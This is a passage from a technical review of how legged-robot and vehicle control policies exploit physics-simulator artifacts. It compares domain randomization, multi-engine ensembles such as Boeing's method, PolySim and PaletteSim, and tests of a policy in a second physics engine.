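| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft (a spring under each foot) | Trampoline-like jumps, with the highest reward | Lost balance and fell within a few time steps |
| Hard (force only at contact) | Walking, sometimes with erratic foot placement | Already trained with it |
| Smoothed hard contact | Smooth walking | Kept walking |

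The soft floor pushed back with 12,000 newtons per meter of depth, with very little damping. Under the published force law, a 10 kg body landing at 1 meter per second would sink almost 4 centimeters and get back about 98 percent of its energy. Jumping therefore took little energy, and Schwarke and colleagues attribute the higher reward to this.

This comes close to passing all three steps of the earlier test for an exploit. The team measured the overlap between foot and floor, which was deepest with soft contact. A soft-contact policy failed when they ran it unchanged with hard contact. When they trained new policies with more accurate contact, the jumping disappeared. But they reran only one soft-contact policy, and switching contact models changed friction and timing as well as springiness. They also trained new policies instead of continuing to train the old one.

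Randomizing mass and friction might not have helped, because every simulated floor would still have been a trampoline.

Hard contact was the most accurate of the three models, but the policy trained with it learned erratic steps, probably because the abrupt forces gave the training algorithm misleading derivatives. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which doesn't use those derivatives, learned a stable gait with the same hard contact. The erratic steps therefore came from combining hard contact with a derivative-based algorithm, and the policy wasn't benefiting from an error in the simulator.

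Smoothing multiplies the contact force by

1 / (1 + e^(−κd)),

where d is the depth of the foot below the surface and κ sets how sharply the force switches on. At κ = 100 per meter, a foot still 1 centimeter above the floor receives about 27 percent of the full contact force. At κ = 1,000, it receives less than 0.01 percent. Force acting across a gap is itself a physical error, but policies trained even at κ = 100 kept walking under hard contact. The team also tried raising κ from 100 to 1,000 during training, which gradually removes the error before the policy is finished.

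In *DiffSim2Real*, Bagajo, Schwarke and colleagues (2024) transferred a policy trained with smoothed contact to a real ANYmal. They believe it was the first real four-legged robot to walk after training entirely in a differentiable simulator. The usual soft and hard contact models had produced no transferable gait with this training method. Besides smoothing contact, they used domain randomization and measured motor parameters, and they hadn't yet worked out how much randomization was needed. The robot walked only on flat ground, and they give no success rate.

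### When the usual ranges omit the problem

Randomization can also fail because it leaves out the property that matters. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged robot made by Lenovo. They randomized joint inertia, damping, motor strength, ground friction, payload and center of mass. The real robot could walk backward but fell when it walked forward, even though the same policy had performed best in a second simulator.

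The missing property was static friction in the joints, which resists motion even at very low speed. Overcoming it took 0.98 percent of the maximum torque in Saturn Lite's lower-leg motor, compared with 0.13 percent in the Go1 robot. Waterproof seals caused much of the difference, and removing them cut the friction by 70 percent.

Adding the measured friction to the simulation didn't solve the problem, because the robot stood still throughout training. Early in training, a policy's commands are mostly random, and friction absorbed much of the motion they produced. Raising the friction in small steps produced a policy that shook badly on the real robot. The team finally drew the friction at random from 0 to 1.2 times its measured value. Some simulated robots then had almost no friction and could learn to move, while others resembled the real one. This policy walked steadily and climbed stairs.

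Hu and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate the real motors, using data from the robot walking backward. With it, the robot could walk forward on flat ground but couldn't climb stairs. They don't report the number of trials behind these outcomes, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

Randomization here both prepared the policy for uncertain friction and made the task easy enough to learn. The original failure was still an ordinary modelling error. The policy had learned commands that were wrong for the real joints, and a policy trained with the right friction range could walk again.

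### What randomization costs

A policy that can't distinguish between simulators has to use behavior that works in all of them. A robot pushing off with its feet can accelerate at no more than about 0.5 meters per second squared on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.05, and nearly 15 meters per second squared on one with a coefficient of 1.5. A policy trained on both floors may learn to push gently everywhere. The review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) describes the result as an average solution that isn't tailored to the actual robot.

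On Minitaur, randomization made rewards vary less between simulated conditions but also lowered their average. On Laikago, it reduced the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second, both in simulation and on the robot. It also did not make Laikago's policies more robust in general. For pacing without velocity feedback, it raised the longest tolerable delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds, a gain the real robot did not need, but cut the added mass the simulated robot could carry from 18 to 9 kg.

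Too little variation can hurt accuracy more than too much. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.20 meters per second with tuned randomization ranges, 0.27 with wide ranges and 0.35 with narrow ones. The tuned ranges predictably did best, since the researchers had chosen them to balance accuracy and robustness.

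Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Beyond Domain Randomization*. They trained policies for TRON 1, a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg, in Isaac Sim. They then tested the policies in MuJoCo with a 15 kg load and, separately, on a slippery floor (friction coefficient 0.25).

| Training method | Success with the load | Success on the slippery floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
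| Narrow randomization (covers neither condition) | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization (covers both) | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomization with a network that infers conditions | 70% | 95% |
| Simulation fitted to data from the test condition | 96% | 0% |
| Policy adapted in a learned model | 97% | 99% |

With wide randomization, the robot crouched so deeply that it walked on its knees. This kept it stable, but Dai and colleagues counted it as failure because the task required upright walking. The two zeros therefore reflect this gait, not repeated falls. The policy that could infer its conditions had trained on the same wide ranges and mostly walked upright, so the wide ranges alone don't explain the crouch. Fitting the simulation failed on the slippery floor because the procedure estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89, more than three times its true value.

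These losses make exploits harder to identify. A lower simulated score under randomization isn't enough to tell whether an exploit has stopped working or the policy no longer uses a fast gait that real physics allows.

Making a simulation harder or more realistic can also hinder learning. Bagajo and colleagues found that more randomization delayed convergence. On Cassie, the memoryless policies trained with randomization shook so badly that the team didn't risk testing them on the robot. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues argue that realistic motor settings cause a similar problem for large humanoids. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its weight grows eightfold and its limbs become twice as long, so its joints need about 16 times the stiffness, but its motors provide only about eight times the torque. Random variations in the commands then reach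 the torque limit sooner, so the policy has less room to discover how to walk.

Morgenstein and colleagues propose learning the gait under easier physics first. For Apptronik's Apollo humanoid, they trained a policy with soft joints and no joint friction, delay or torque limits, along with a network that predicts the robot's next pose. A new policy then learned to reproduce the predicted poses in a carefully validated MuJoCo model, and they ran that policy on the real robot. The easy simulation could allow impossible motions. The later training would penalize any that the validated model couldn't reproduce, but not exploits that also worked in that model. They present a single case, with no success rates and no comparison with a policy trained directly in the validated model, so their evidence that realism impeded learning is limited.

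They also say that heavy randomization has fallen out of use as teams measure their robots more carefully. That may be true of their part of the field, but several recent robot-hand projects combine heavy randomization with careful measurement, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends this combination for tasks that demand precision or high performance.

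### Errors in a learned simulator

Dai and colleagues' own method replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. They pretrain the network in simulation, adjust it with about 30 minutes of data from the target condition, and continue training the policy inside it. This avoids the crouch because the policy has to handle only one condition. On the real robot, the original policy, trained with narrow randomization, failed every trial. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oily surface.

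A learned simulator has errors of its own. When Dai and colleagues trained the network on data from a single policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed immediately in the full physics simulator. The training data included too few of the states the other policy would visit. When the same amount of data came from 320 policies instead of one, the adapted policy's normalized score in the full simulator rose from 0.15 to 0.90.

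The team also penalized the policy for entering states where several versions of the network disagreed. Without the penalty, success on the slippery floor fell from 94 to 78 percent, a drop they attribute to the policy exploiting uncertain predictions. A penalty ten times stronger lowered success to 60 percent because the policy explored too little. Errors also built up over longer simulated runs. Success was 94 percent with 2-second runs but 13 percent with 20-second runs.

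## Does training in several physics engines remove more than randomizing one?

Training one policy in several physics engines can remove exploits that parameter randomization leaves in place, but only if the engines don't share the errors that make those exploits possible. In experiments with a small biped, an underwater vehicle and a humanoid, policies trained in several engines mostly transferred better than policies trained in one. However, none of these experiments measured exploits directly, and only two compared training in several engines with randomizing the parameters of one.

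### Evolving a walk in four engines

Boeing wanted to automate the hardest step in Jakobi's method, deciding which features of a simulation have a basis in reality. Different programmers write different engines and choose different approximations. A controller can rely on results the engines agree on, while the differences between engines act like Jakobi's variation between trials. This assumes that each engine matches the real world more often than not.

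The test robot, Andy 2, stood 35 centimeters tall, weighed 700 grams and had five motors in each leg. Its controller was a set of smooth curves that gave each joint a target over one walking cycle and adjusted it to the tilt of the torso. A genetic algorithm bred a population of 100 controllers for 500 generations. The score combined distance, speed, the height and orientation of the torso, and the position of the feet. Boeing scored each gait as follows:

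1. Run the gait in four engines, one after another.
2. If a run ends early in any engine, for instance because the robot falls, give the gait a total of zero and skip the remaining engines.
3. Otherwise, normalize the score from each engine by subtracting that engine's average for the previous generation and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Add up the four normalized scores.

The second step disqualifies a gait that falls in any engine, so one that gained speed in one engine because a foot sank into the floor still had to stay upright in the other three. The third step keeps an engine with high raw scores from dominating the total. Novodex, the forerunner of PhysX, consistently gave higher raw scores than ODE.

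Boeing evolved eight gaits in an ensemble of physics engines and eight more in single engines, then ran all 16 on the robot. All eight ensemble gaits walked, and six took more than ten steps, matching a hand-designed gait. Boeing counted two of the single-engine gaits as transferring to the robot, but one of these managed half a step at best, which Boeing attributes to luck. The other, evolved in ODE, did better on the robot than one of the ensemble gaits, but a second ODE gait failed.

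Even if both partial successes count as successes, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten of the 16 gaits would then have succeeded, and random assignment would put eight of those ten in the ensemble group about once in 286 times.

It is less clear what the ensemble removed. A single engine repeats a run exactly, so a gait can come to depend on a foot striking the floor at one precise moment. Another engine might include air resistance or detect the collision slightly later, and the robot would fall. Boeing uses this example to explain why the ensemble should help, but such a gait is fragile and doesn't necessarily exploit the simulator. Randomizing mass and friction would also have disturbed the timing. Boeing didn't evolve any gaits in one engine with randomized parameters, so the experiment can't show that the ensemble did more than parameter randomization would have. Boeing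 also didn't measure how deeply the robots' feet sank into the simulated floor in the failed gaits.

With one of the failed gaits, the robot walked steadily in the engine used for training, but in another engine it rocked from side to side on the spot and fell after about five seconds. The real robot attempted a step and fell, so the second engine predicted the failure but not the movement that led to it.

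Some of the gaits that survived were awkward. In one, the robot dragged and twisted its left foot along the floor and scraped its right foot sideways. Its simulated footprints showed roughly the same pattern. This gait worked on a real floor, though an engineer who judged gaits by appearance might have rejected it as an exploit. Other ensemble gaits drifted to one side, both on the robot and in some of the engines.

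Two engines took 1.8 times as long to run as one, and five took about 4.5 times as long. That was still less than a fifth of the time Boeing had needed for an earlier robot with Dynamechs, a more precise simulator. Two of four gaits evolved in Dynamechs worked on that robot, and the best averaged 4.1 steps over ten trials. Boeing concludes that several rough engines are more reliable than one precise engine. The comparison is loose, because the earlier robot weighed twice as much and its worn motors may have contributed to its falls.

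### When the engines share an assumption

Around generation 350 of one run, the best gait's score rose in three engines and fell in the fourth. Boeing considers two explanations, which could both be true. The fourth engine may have been inaccurate, or the other three may have shared an assumption, such as the same method of detecting collisions, and rewarded the same mistake. Only a test on the robot could distinguish between these cases.

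Boeing found clearer evidence of shared assumptions with Mako, a 1.34-meter underwater vehicle that had to use sonar to follow a pool wall at a distance of one meter. The genetic algorithm adjusted three numbers in Mako's steering controller. The simpler simulations applied drag and lift directly to the hull. The others used smoothed particle hydrodynamics, which represents water as particles that push on each other and on the hull.

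The particle model allows an exploit much like the push from a sunken foot. As the vehicle approaches the wall, particles can bunch up in front of it and then push it away with unrealistic force. The drag-and-lift model has no particles, but it also leaves out the wall's effect on the water.

Controllers evolved with one water model generally worked in other engines that used the same model, but the three that Boeing tested in the pool all failed to follow the wall. Two had evolved with the drag-and-lift model, one in PhysX and one in another engine, Newton, and the third had evolved with particles in PhysX. A controller evolved with both models kept a steady distance from the wall in five trials, apart from a stretch of faulty sonar readings in one. The sample is tiny, with one controller tested per method, but the result fits the argument that an ensemble gains more from a different physical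 model than from another program with the same model.

### Three simulators and a humanoid

Boeing and Bräunl presented the method in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap* (2012). *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) cites that paper alongside a 2016 paper by Eaton on evolving whole-body movements for the NAO humanoid with two simulators. By 2025, software such as HumanoidVerse and RoboVerse let users switch engines without rewriting a task. PolySim, a system by Lei and colleagues, trains a single policy in several engines at once, which they say neither framework does.

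PolySim gives the learning algorithm the same interface to every simulator and matches friction, motor gains and other settings as closely as possible, but the simulators still differ in how they solve contacts and step through time. Lei and colleagues trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate 14 recorded motions, using Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, then tested each policy in simulators it hadn't trained in. A run failed if the average position error across the body exceeded half a meter at any time.

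| Test simulator, absent from training | Success after training in one simulator | Success after training in an ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac Gym | Genesis 4.3%, Isaac Sim 14.3% | Both: 40.0% |
| Isaac Sim | Genesis 72.1%, Isaac Gym 32.1% | Both: 82.9% |
| MuJoCo | Genesis 12.1%, Isaac Sim 3.6% | Both: 10.0% |
| MuJoCo | Genesis 12.1%, Isaac Sim 3.6%, Isaac Gym 50.0% | All three: 56.4% |

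Lei and colleagues summarize the MuJoCo result as an improvement of 52.8 percent over an Isaac Sim baseline. The improvement is in percentage points, from 3.6 to 56.4 percent, and Isaac Sim was the weakest of the three single simulators. The best, Isaac Gym, reached 50.0 percent, so the ensemble gained only 6.4 points over it. Each of the 14 motions can contribute up to 7.1 points to the average, so a change in one motion could account for nearly all of that gain.

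When Isaac Gym was the unseen simulator, training in both Genesis and Isaac Sim raised success to 40.0 percent, more than the sum of the success rates from training in each alone. But in MuJoCo, training in both did slightly worse than training in Genesis alone, so adding a simulator doesn't reliably help.

These results also reflect differences other than contact. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both run on versions of PhysX, but the policy trained only in Isaac Gym succeeded in 32.1 percent of runs in Isaac Sim, and the one trained only in Isaac Sim succeeded in 14.3 percent of runs in Isaac Gym. Policies can therefore transfer poorly even between simulators that use the same family of engines, perhaps because of differences in settings or robot models. Many of the failures that an ensemble prevents may come from ordinary modelling errors of this kind.

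Ensemble training can also lower success in a simulator the policy was trained in. The policy trained in all three simulators succeeded in 92.9 percent of runs in Isaac Gym, compared with 100 percent for the policy trained only there. The 7-point drop could come from losing an exploit that didn't work across all three simulators, or from having to compromise between three sets of physics. An engineer would have to measure the contacts in the runs that differed to tell which explanation is right.

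Training has to mix the simulators throughout. For five motions, Lei and colleagues also trained policies in one simulator after another. This improved success by 3.5 percent in an unseen Isaac Sim and 4.9 percent in an unseen Genesis, but lowered it in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. Training in three simulators in sequence gave results 10.7 percent worse in Isaac Gym than training in two, even when Isaac Gym was one of the training simulators. Lei and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. Sequential training is also weaker against exploits, because once training moves on, earlier engines no longer penalize behaviors that fail in them.

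Morgenstein and colleagues also trained Apollo in two stages, first in IsaacLab and then in MuJoCo, so they never scored the same policy in both engines during training.

Running the simulators in parallel takes only slightly longer than running the slowest one alone. One training iteration took 2.1 seconds in Isaac Gym, 4.7 in Genesis and 5.0 with all three. Switching from Isaac Gym alone to all three would therefore make each iteration take about 2.4 times as long.

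### PolySim against parameter randomization

Lei and colleagues compared PolySim with parameter randomization on a single motion, called Kobe. Two policies trained in one simulator each with randomized parameters, and two others trained in ensembles. The MuJoCo results were:

| Training | Success in MuJoCo | Average position error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac Gym, randomized parameters | 10% | 296 mm |
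| Isaac Sim, randomized parameters | 10% | 273 mm |
| Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym | 10% | 178 mm |
| Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and Genesis | 100% | 199 mm |

The two-simulator ensemble tracked the motion more closely than the randomized policies but succeeded no more often. The success rate rose only when Genesis was added to the ensemble. The comparison included no policy trained in Genesis alone with randomized parameters, so the improvement may have come from Genesis itself rather than the number of engines.

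This one motion may also explain the small gain over Isaac Gym in the main experiment. Increasing the success rate on one of 14 motions from 10 to 100 percent raises the average by 6.4 points. If Kobe was among the 14, and if the Isaac Gym policy without randomization also succeeded in 10 percent of its runs, Kobe alone could account for the whole difference.

Lei and colleagues report that every policy they tried on the real G1 worked without further training. They don't say how many trials they ran, and they didn't test a policy trained in a single engine for comparison. Training also combined several simulators with randomized parameters, so we can't tell which of the two made the policies succeed.

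### What the PolySim theorem requires

Lei and colleagues support their method with a theorem. They define the sim-to-real gap of a simulator as the largest difference, over all the policies under consideration, between the reward in simulation and in reality. They first derive an upper limit:

gap ≤ L × γ/(1 − γ) × Δ.

Δ is the largest error the simulator makes in predicting the next state, over all states and actions. L is how sharply a policy's expected future reward can change with the robot's state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99 the middle term is 99, so small errors in each step can add up to a large difference in reward.

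The next part of the theorem concerns a hypothetical simulator that chooses one of the engines at random at every time step, with fixed probabilities. If some choice of probabilities gives a smaller Δ than any single engine, the limit on the gap is lower too. A lower limit alone doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, so the proof that the gap is smaller also assumes that some policies come close to the limit for the best single engine.

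The condition on Δ is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose that a real foot slides 10 millimeters, while engine A predicts 8 and engine B predicts 12. The average of the predictions is exactly right. But a simulator that switches between the engines predicts either 8 or 12, so it is wrong by 2 millimeters every time. The theorem measures error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one set of predicted outcomes has to shift to match another. If the real outcome is a fixed value r, and the simulator uses engine A with probability w and engine B otherwise, with predictions a and b, this distance is

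w|a − r| + (1 − w)|b − r|.

When real physics has one definite outcome in a situation, a mixture's error there can't be less than the smaller of the two engines' errors. A mixture can therefore reduce Δ, the worst error across situations, only if the engines make their largest errors in different situations. For example, engine A might be wrong by 10 millimeters on hard landings and exact on sliding feet, and engine B the reverse. Each engine's worst error is 10 millimeters, but an even mixture averages their errors in each situation, so its worst error is 5.

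The mixture's worst error also depends on how often each engine is used. Using engine A 90 percent of the time would raise the worst error in this example from 5 millimeters to 9. If A's largest error were 2 millimeters, and B were off by 10 in the same situation and in the same direction, an even mixture would be off by 6, which is worse than using A alone. Choosing good probabilities requires knowing how far each engine departs from real physics, and PolySim's simulated training doesn't measure that.

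PolySim's training also differs from the simulator in the theorem. Each simulated run stays in one engine, so a policy that can tell the engines apart has time to adapt to the one it is in. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that a well-chosen ensemble can help, but it doesn't guarantee this for the policies that Lei and colleagues trained.

### Responses between the engines

If no engine in an ensemble reproduces the contact between the real foot and the ground, switching between engines doesn't supply the missing response, as Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaletteSim*. They trained a neural network on 251,000 simulated trajectories to imitate the contacts in MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim. Ordinary equations calculate how the bodies would move without contact, and the network corrects the result for contacts and joint limits.

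Two adjustable numbers set which engine the network resembles. During training, each engine had its own region of values. Values between those regions produce intermediate responses, so if one engine predicts a slide of 8 millimeters and another predicts 12, the simulator can in effect predict 10, which switching between the two engines would miss.

In one recorded box toss, the best prediction from the original engines, across all masses tested, missed the real landing point by 7.0 millimeters, while the fitted network missed by 0.10 millimeters. This is only one example, but the advantage also held on recordings left out of the fitting. Intermediate settings reduced prediction loss by 20.4 percent for a walking G1 and 8.1 percent for box tosses, compared with the best single-engine setting.

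Son and colleagues then trained a walking policy in PaletteSim, with a new random engine setting in every episode, and compared it on a real G1 with a policy trained in MJWarp. Both policies trained with the same reward and the same randomization of physical parameters. Over 16 walking settings, the PaletteSim policy strayed from the commanded path 25.9 percent less on average.

This is the most direct hardware comparison so far between varying parameters alone and varying contact as well. But one policy trained in a neural simulator and the other in a conventional one, so contact variation wasn't the only difference. Training a third policy in PaletteSim with the engine setting fixed would have separated the two effects. The MJWarp policy walked well enough for the team to compare its path, so it can't have depended completely on a simulator exploit.

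A neural simulator can add its own errors for a policy to exploit, as Dai and colleagues found with their learned model. It also lacks any effect that all its source simulators leave out. Son and colleagues configured all four engines without motor backlash or body deformation, so no setting reproduces these effects.

### Veto or average

Boeing's ensemble gives a gait a total of zero if it fails in one engine. PolySim pools experience from all its simulators to improve one policy, so a failure in one of them lowers the average reward without disqualifying the behavior.

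The earlier example shows what this changes. The honest gait always scores 6, the severe exploit 10 with the artifact and 0 without it, and the mild exploit 10 and 5. Suppose that only the severe exploit ever makes the robot fall. With four engines and no normalization, the average scores are:

| Engines with the artifact | Severe exploit, averaged | Severe exploit, with veto | Mild exploit, with or without veto |
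| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 2 of 4 | 5.0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 3 of 4 | 7.5 | 0 | 8.75 |
| 4 of 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With averaging, the severe exploit beats the honest gait when three engines share the artifact. The veto rejects that exploit as long as at least one engine lacks the artifact. But the veto applies only to runs that end early. The mild exploit keeps the robot upright in every engine, so it beats the honest gait even if just one engine contains the artifact.

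Normalizing the scores doesn't prevent a gait from getting a high total by doing well in only one engine. A gait that scores three standard deviations above average in one engine and half a standard deviation below average in each of the other three has a total of 1.5, compared with 0 for an average gait.

With the veto, one faulty engine can reject a gait that would work on the robot. Boeing found that about 11.6 percent of the simulated gaits ended early, so evolution could still select from most of them. The rejected gaits were never tested on the robot, so it is unknown whether any would have worked. Boeing also suggests combining the engines' scores by their median, which would limit the influence of one unusual engine. This helps when that engine is wrong, but it weakens the filter when that engine is the only one without the artifact.

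As with randomized parameters, a policy that can recognize its engine can evade either rule more easily. Andy 2's controller had no memory and sensed only the tilt of its torso, so it had little chance of recognizing its engine. PaletteSim's settings are continuous, so a policy with memory has no short list of engines to learn. But each setting stays fixed for a whole episode, which gives the policy time to infer how contact behaves.

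EPOpt falls between averaging and a veto. Suppose the runs were divided evenly among the four engines and EPOpt trained on the worst half. The severe exploit would score at most 5 unless all four engines shared the artifact. The mild exploit would score 5 if one or two engines had the artifact, so the honest gait would win, but 7.5 if three did. Unlike the veto, this rule can reject an exploit that never makes the robot fall. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, EPOpt also adapts its set of simulators as data from the real robot arrive. With an ensemble of engines, that step could help estimate the probabilities that PolySim's theorem takes as given.

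## What does a test in a second physics engine show, and what does it miss?

A cross-simulator test shows whether a policy depends on the engine it was trained in, but not why. A sound policy may fail because the two engines simulate the task differently, even if the task offers nothing to exploit, and an exploit may pass because both engines share the error it relies on. The test is still attractive because it needs no extra training and no robot.

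### How far engines disagree

Boeing evolved walking gaits in four engines at once and also compared engines on simple tasks with known answers. According to the thesis abstract, none of thirteen engines was adequate in all respects, but the benchmark chapter has results for only seven.

| Task | Best result | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sphere falls freely | Novodex | Newton, with over 40 times the error of a standard integrator |
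| A box starts to slide as its slope steepens | Newton | True Axis |
| A chain of linked spheres hangs between two boxes | ODE | Newton, with about 30 times the error of the others |
| 64 small spheres drop into a funnel | Jiggle and Bullet | Novodex, ODE and Tokamak, where spheres fell through the wall |

This Newton is an older engine, unrelated to the recent one of the same name. True Axis modelled friction worst but bouncing best. The results also depended on settings. Bullet held the spheres at 100 steps per second but let them through at 15, while True Axis still held them at 5. Boeing acknowledges that some failures may have come from how the common interface passed the funnel's shape to the engines.

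In one test, Boeing dropped three simulated spheres on top of one another, and every engine balanced them in a tower. This is mathematically correct for perfectly centered spheres but unrealistic, because no real drop is perfectly centered. None of the engines added the small disturbances that would topple the tower, so a policy that relied on such a balance could pass in all of them.

These rankings are out of date, but later comparisons also found that the best engine depends on the task. Erez, Tassa and Todorov's 2015 study, which included the grasping test described earlier, compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. According to the summary in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020), MuJoCo was the most accurate and fastest for robotics, but ODE was fastest on a task with 27 capsules, which is closer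 to what game engines do.

Tuning each engine to real data reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) reports that tuning brought simulated results closer to real recordings, but which engine did best still depended on the scenario. Friction and maximum motor speed strongly affected transfer, and each had to stay within a narrow range.

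Such differences can be large enough to defeat a trained policy. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained policies on standard tasks, using 100 random seeds for each combination of task, algorithm and engine. A seed sets the random numbers used in training, so each one produces a different policy. In the cart-pole task, a cart moves along a rail to keep a hinged pole upright. The maximum score was 200, and one widely used algorithm, PPO, had these averages:

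| Trained in | Score in Bullet | Score in OpenAI Gym | Score in ODE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullet | 194.8 | 25.5 | 13.3 |
| OpenAI Gym | 18.1 | 193.2 | 75.6 |
| ODE | 22.5 | 118.0 | 195.0 |

The Gym version uses hand-written equations of motion instead of a physics engine. All three versions are meant to represent the same physics, and the policies nearly mastered the version they trained in, but no policy transferred successfully between Bullet and either of the other versions.

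### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a researcher runs a policy in a second engine and later establishes whether it was exploiting the first. The result is one of four:

| Policy | Fails in the second engine | Passes in the second engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploits the first engine | Exploit caught | Exploit missed |
| Sound | Sound behavior rejected | Sound behavior passed |

What a result is worth depends on how often each kind of policy passes. Let e be the share of policies that exploit the training engine, q the chance that an exploit passes, and s the chance that a sound policy passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a policy is an exploit is

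eq / [eq + (1 − e)s]

after a pass, and

e(1 − q) / [e(1 − q) + (1 − e)(1 − s)]

after a failure. The following examples assume that one policy in five is an exploit:

| Situation | Exploits that pass (q) | Sound policies that pass (s) | Chance of an exploit after a pass | Chance of an exploit after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different errors, well-matched simulations | 10% | 90% | 3% | 69% |
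| Shared error | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Different errors, badly matched simulations | 10% | 30% | 8% | 24% |

If the engines share the error, the test provides no information, and the probability stays at 20 percent whether the behavior passes or fails. If the simulations are badly matched, a failure provides almost no information, though a pass is still some evidence. These rates are invented, and none of the studies discussed here measures them.

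The closest case to a caught exploit is the trampoline-like gait described earlier, but Schwarke and colleagues changed the contact model instead of moving the policy to a separately written engine. Boeing's second engine correctly predicted that one gait would fail on the robot, but nobody established that the gait exploited the first engine.

No study discussed here confirms that a second simulator missed an exploit either, but testing in one did miss an ordinary modelling error: it did not reveal the joint friction that made Saturn Lite fall. An exploit could be missed in the same way if both simulators lacked the effect that would make it fail.

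Many policies pass a test in a second simulator but are never run on a robot, so we can't tell whether the policy is sound or the test missed an exploit. For example, Lu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Adaptive Fall Recovery Controller for Quadrupeds on Complex Terrains*, trained simulated robots in Isaac Gym to stand up after a fall, then tested the policy in another simulator, Gazebo. They report no loss of performance and conclude that the policy is ready for real robots, but they give no Gazebo success rates or hardware results.

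In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) criticize this practice. They tried several transfer methods on a real robot arm, including two that earlier researchers had tested only between simulators. The more complex methods did no better there than the random forces mentioned earlier, so success between simulators is a poor guide to which method will work best on hardware.

Testing in a second engine may have rejected sound cart-pole policies. Nothing in the task collides, so the policies had no contact error to exploit, yet most of them did badly in other engines. They might have exploited a different error, such as one in how the engine calculates motion from one time step to the next, and nobody tried them on a real cart. A policy that failed in the second engine but worked on the robot would be a clear case of a sound policy being rejected.

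### A friction setting that changed the verdict

The best example of sound behavior passing a test in a second engine also shows that the engine can produce misleading symptoms. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a policy trained in Isaac Gym for the Unitree B1, a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. They ran the policy through a 23-second series of movements with the arm held low, in the middle or high, then repeated the series in MuJoCo.

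In MuJoCo, the robot's feet slid even when it was told to stand still. The team traced this to MuJoCo's softened contacts, which allow creep. They raised the impedance ratio setting from 1 to 100, which makes friction resist sliding more stiffly. The sliding almost disappeared, and the error in the standing robot's speed fell to 0.00 with the arm in any position.

The average errors over the whole series barely changed:

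| Simulator | Forward speed error, m/s (arm low / middle / high) | Turning speed error, rad/s (arm low / middle / high) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac Gym | 0.144 / 0.144 / 0.163 | 0.231 / 0.118 / 0.114 |
| MuJoCo, default | 0.113 / 0.123 / 0.123 | 0.123 / 0.118 / 0.122 |
| MuJoCo, tuned | 0.118 / 0.109 / 0.112 | 0.120 / 0.110 / 0.118 |

Liu and colleagues consider the tuned result artificially good because it comes from unrealistically strong grip, not from a more robust policy. Their warning is fair for the perfect score for standing still, but the creeping feet under the default setting were also an artifact, since a real robot standing on a firm floor normally stays put. A researcher who trusted the default setting might have blamed the policy for a fault in the test engine.

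The policy walked on the real robot with the arm in all three positions, so its pass in the simulator test was correct, though the team doesn't report how many trials it ran. Neither simulator predicted the remaining problems well. Isaac Gym showed persistent oscillations with the arm low that didn't occur on the real robot. The real robot's body shook with the arm high, but MuJoCo's errors were about the same in that position as in the other two.

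### Rotor inertia left at zero

A missing motor property can make a policy fail outright. In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained Cyberdog 2, a small four-legged robot, to rise onto its hind legs and move around. Their training method, also called SKooP, builds in the robot's left-right symmetry and uses a learned model to predict its motion. They trained the policy in Isaac Gym and tested it in MuJoCo.

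Isaac Gym sets rotor inertia, the resistance of a motor's spinning core to changes in speed, to zero by default. Gears multiply the effect of this inertia at the joint. The robot failed in MuJoCo when rotor inertia was also zero there, but at 0.002 or 0.005 kg·m² it didn't fail in any of the runs the team tabulates.

The same policy also worked in Isaac Gym with rotor inertia added, so it wasn't earning its reward by exploiting the missing inertia. The failure more likely came from how MuJoCo handles very light joints, although D'Elia and colleagues don't explain the cause. The policy failed when the MuJoCo test used exactly the same inertia value as training, and a more realistic value fixed the problem. This would be a clear case of the test rejecting sound behavior if the policy had also worked on a real robot, but the team doesn't report a hardware test.

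Some difference between the engines remained after the correction. Across six test conditions, the squared error in turning speed was 1.8 to 3.2 times as high in MuJoCo as in Isaac Gym, while the error in straight-line speed was somewhat lower. Two of the conditions have identical settings, going by the defaults that D'Elia and colleagues list, but their turning errors in Isaac Gym were 0.17 and 0.23. Chance can therefore shift a score by about a third, too little to explain most of the gap between engines. All the tests used one task and went only from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo.

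### Luck that looks like dependence on an engine

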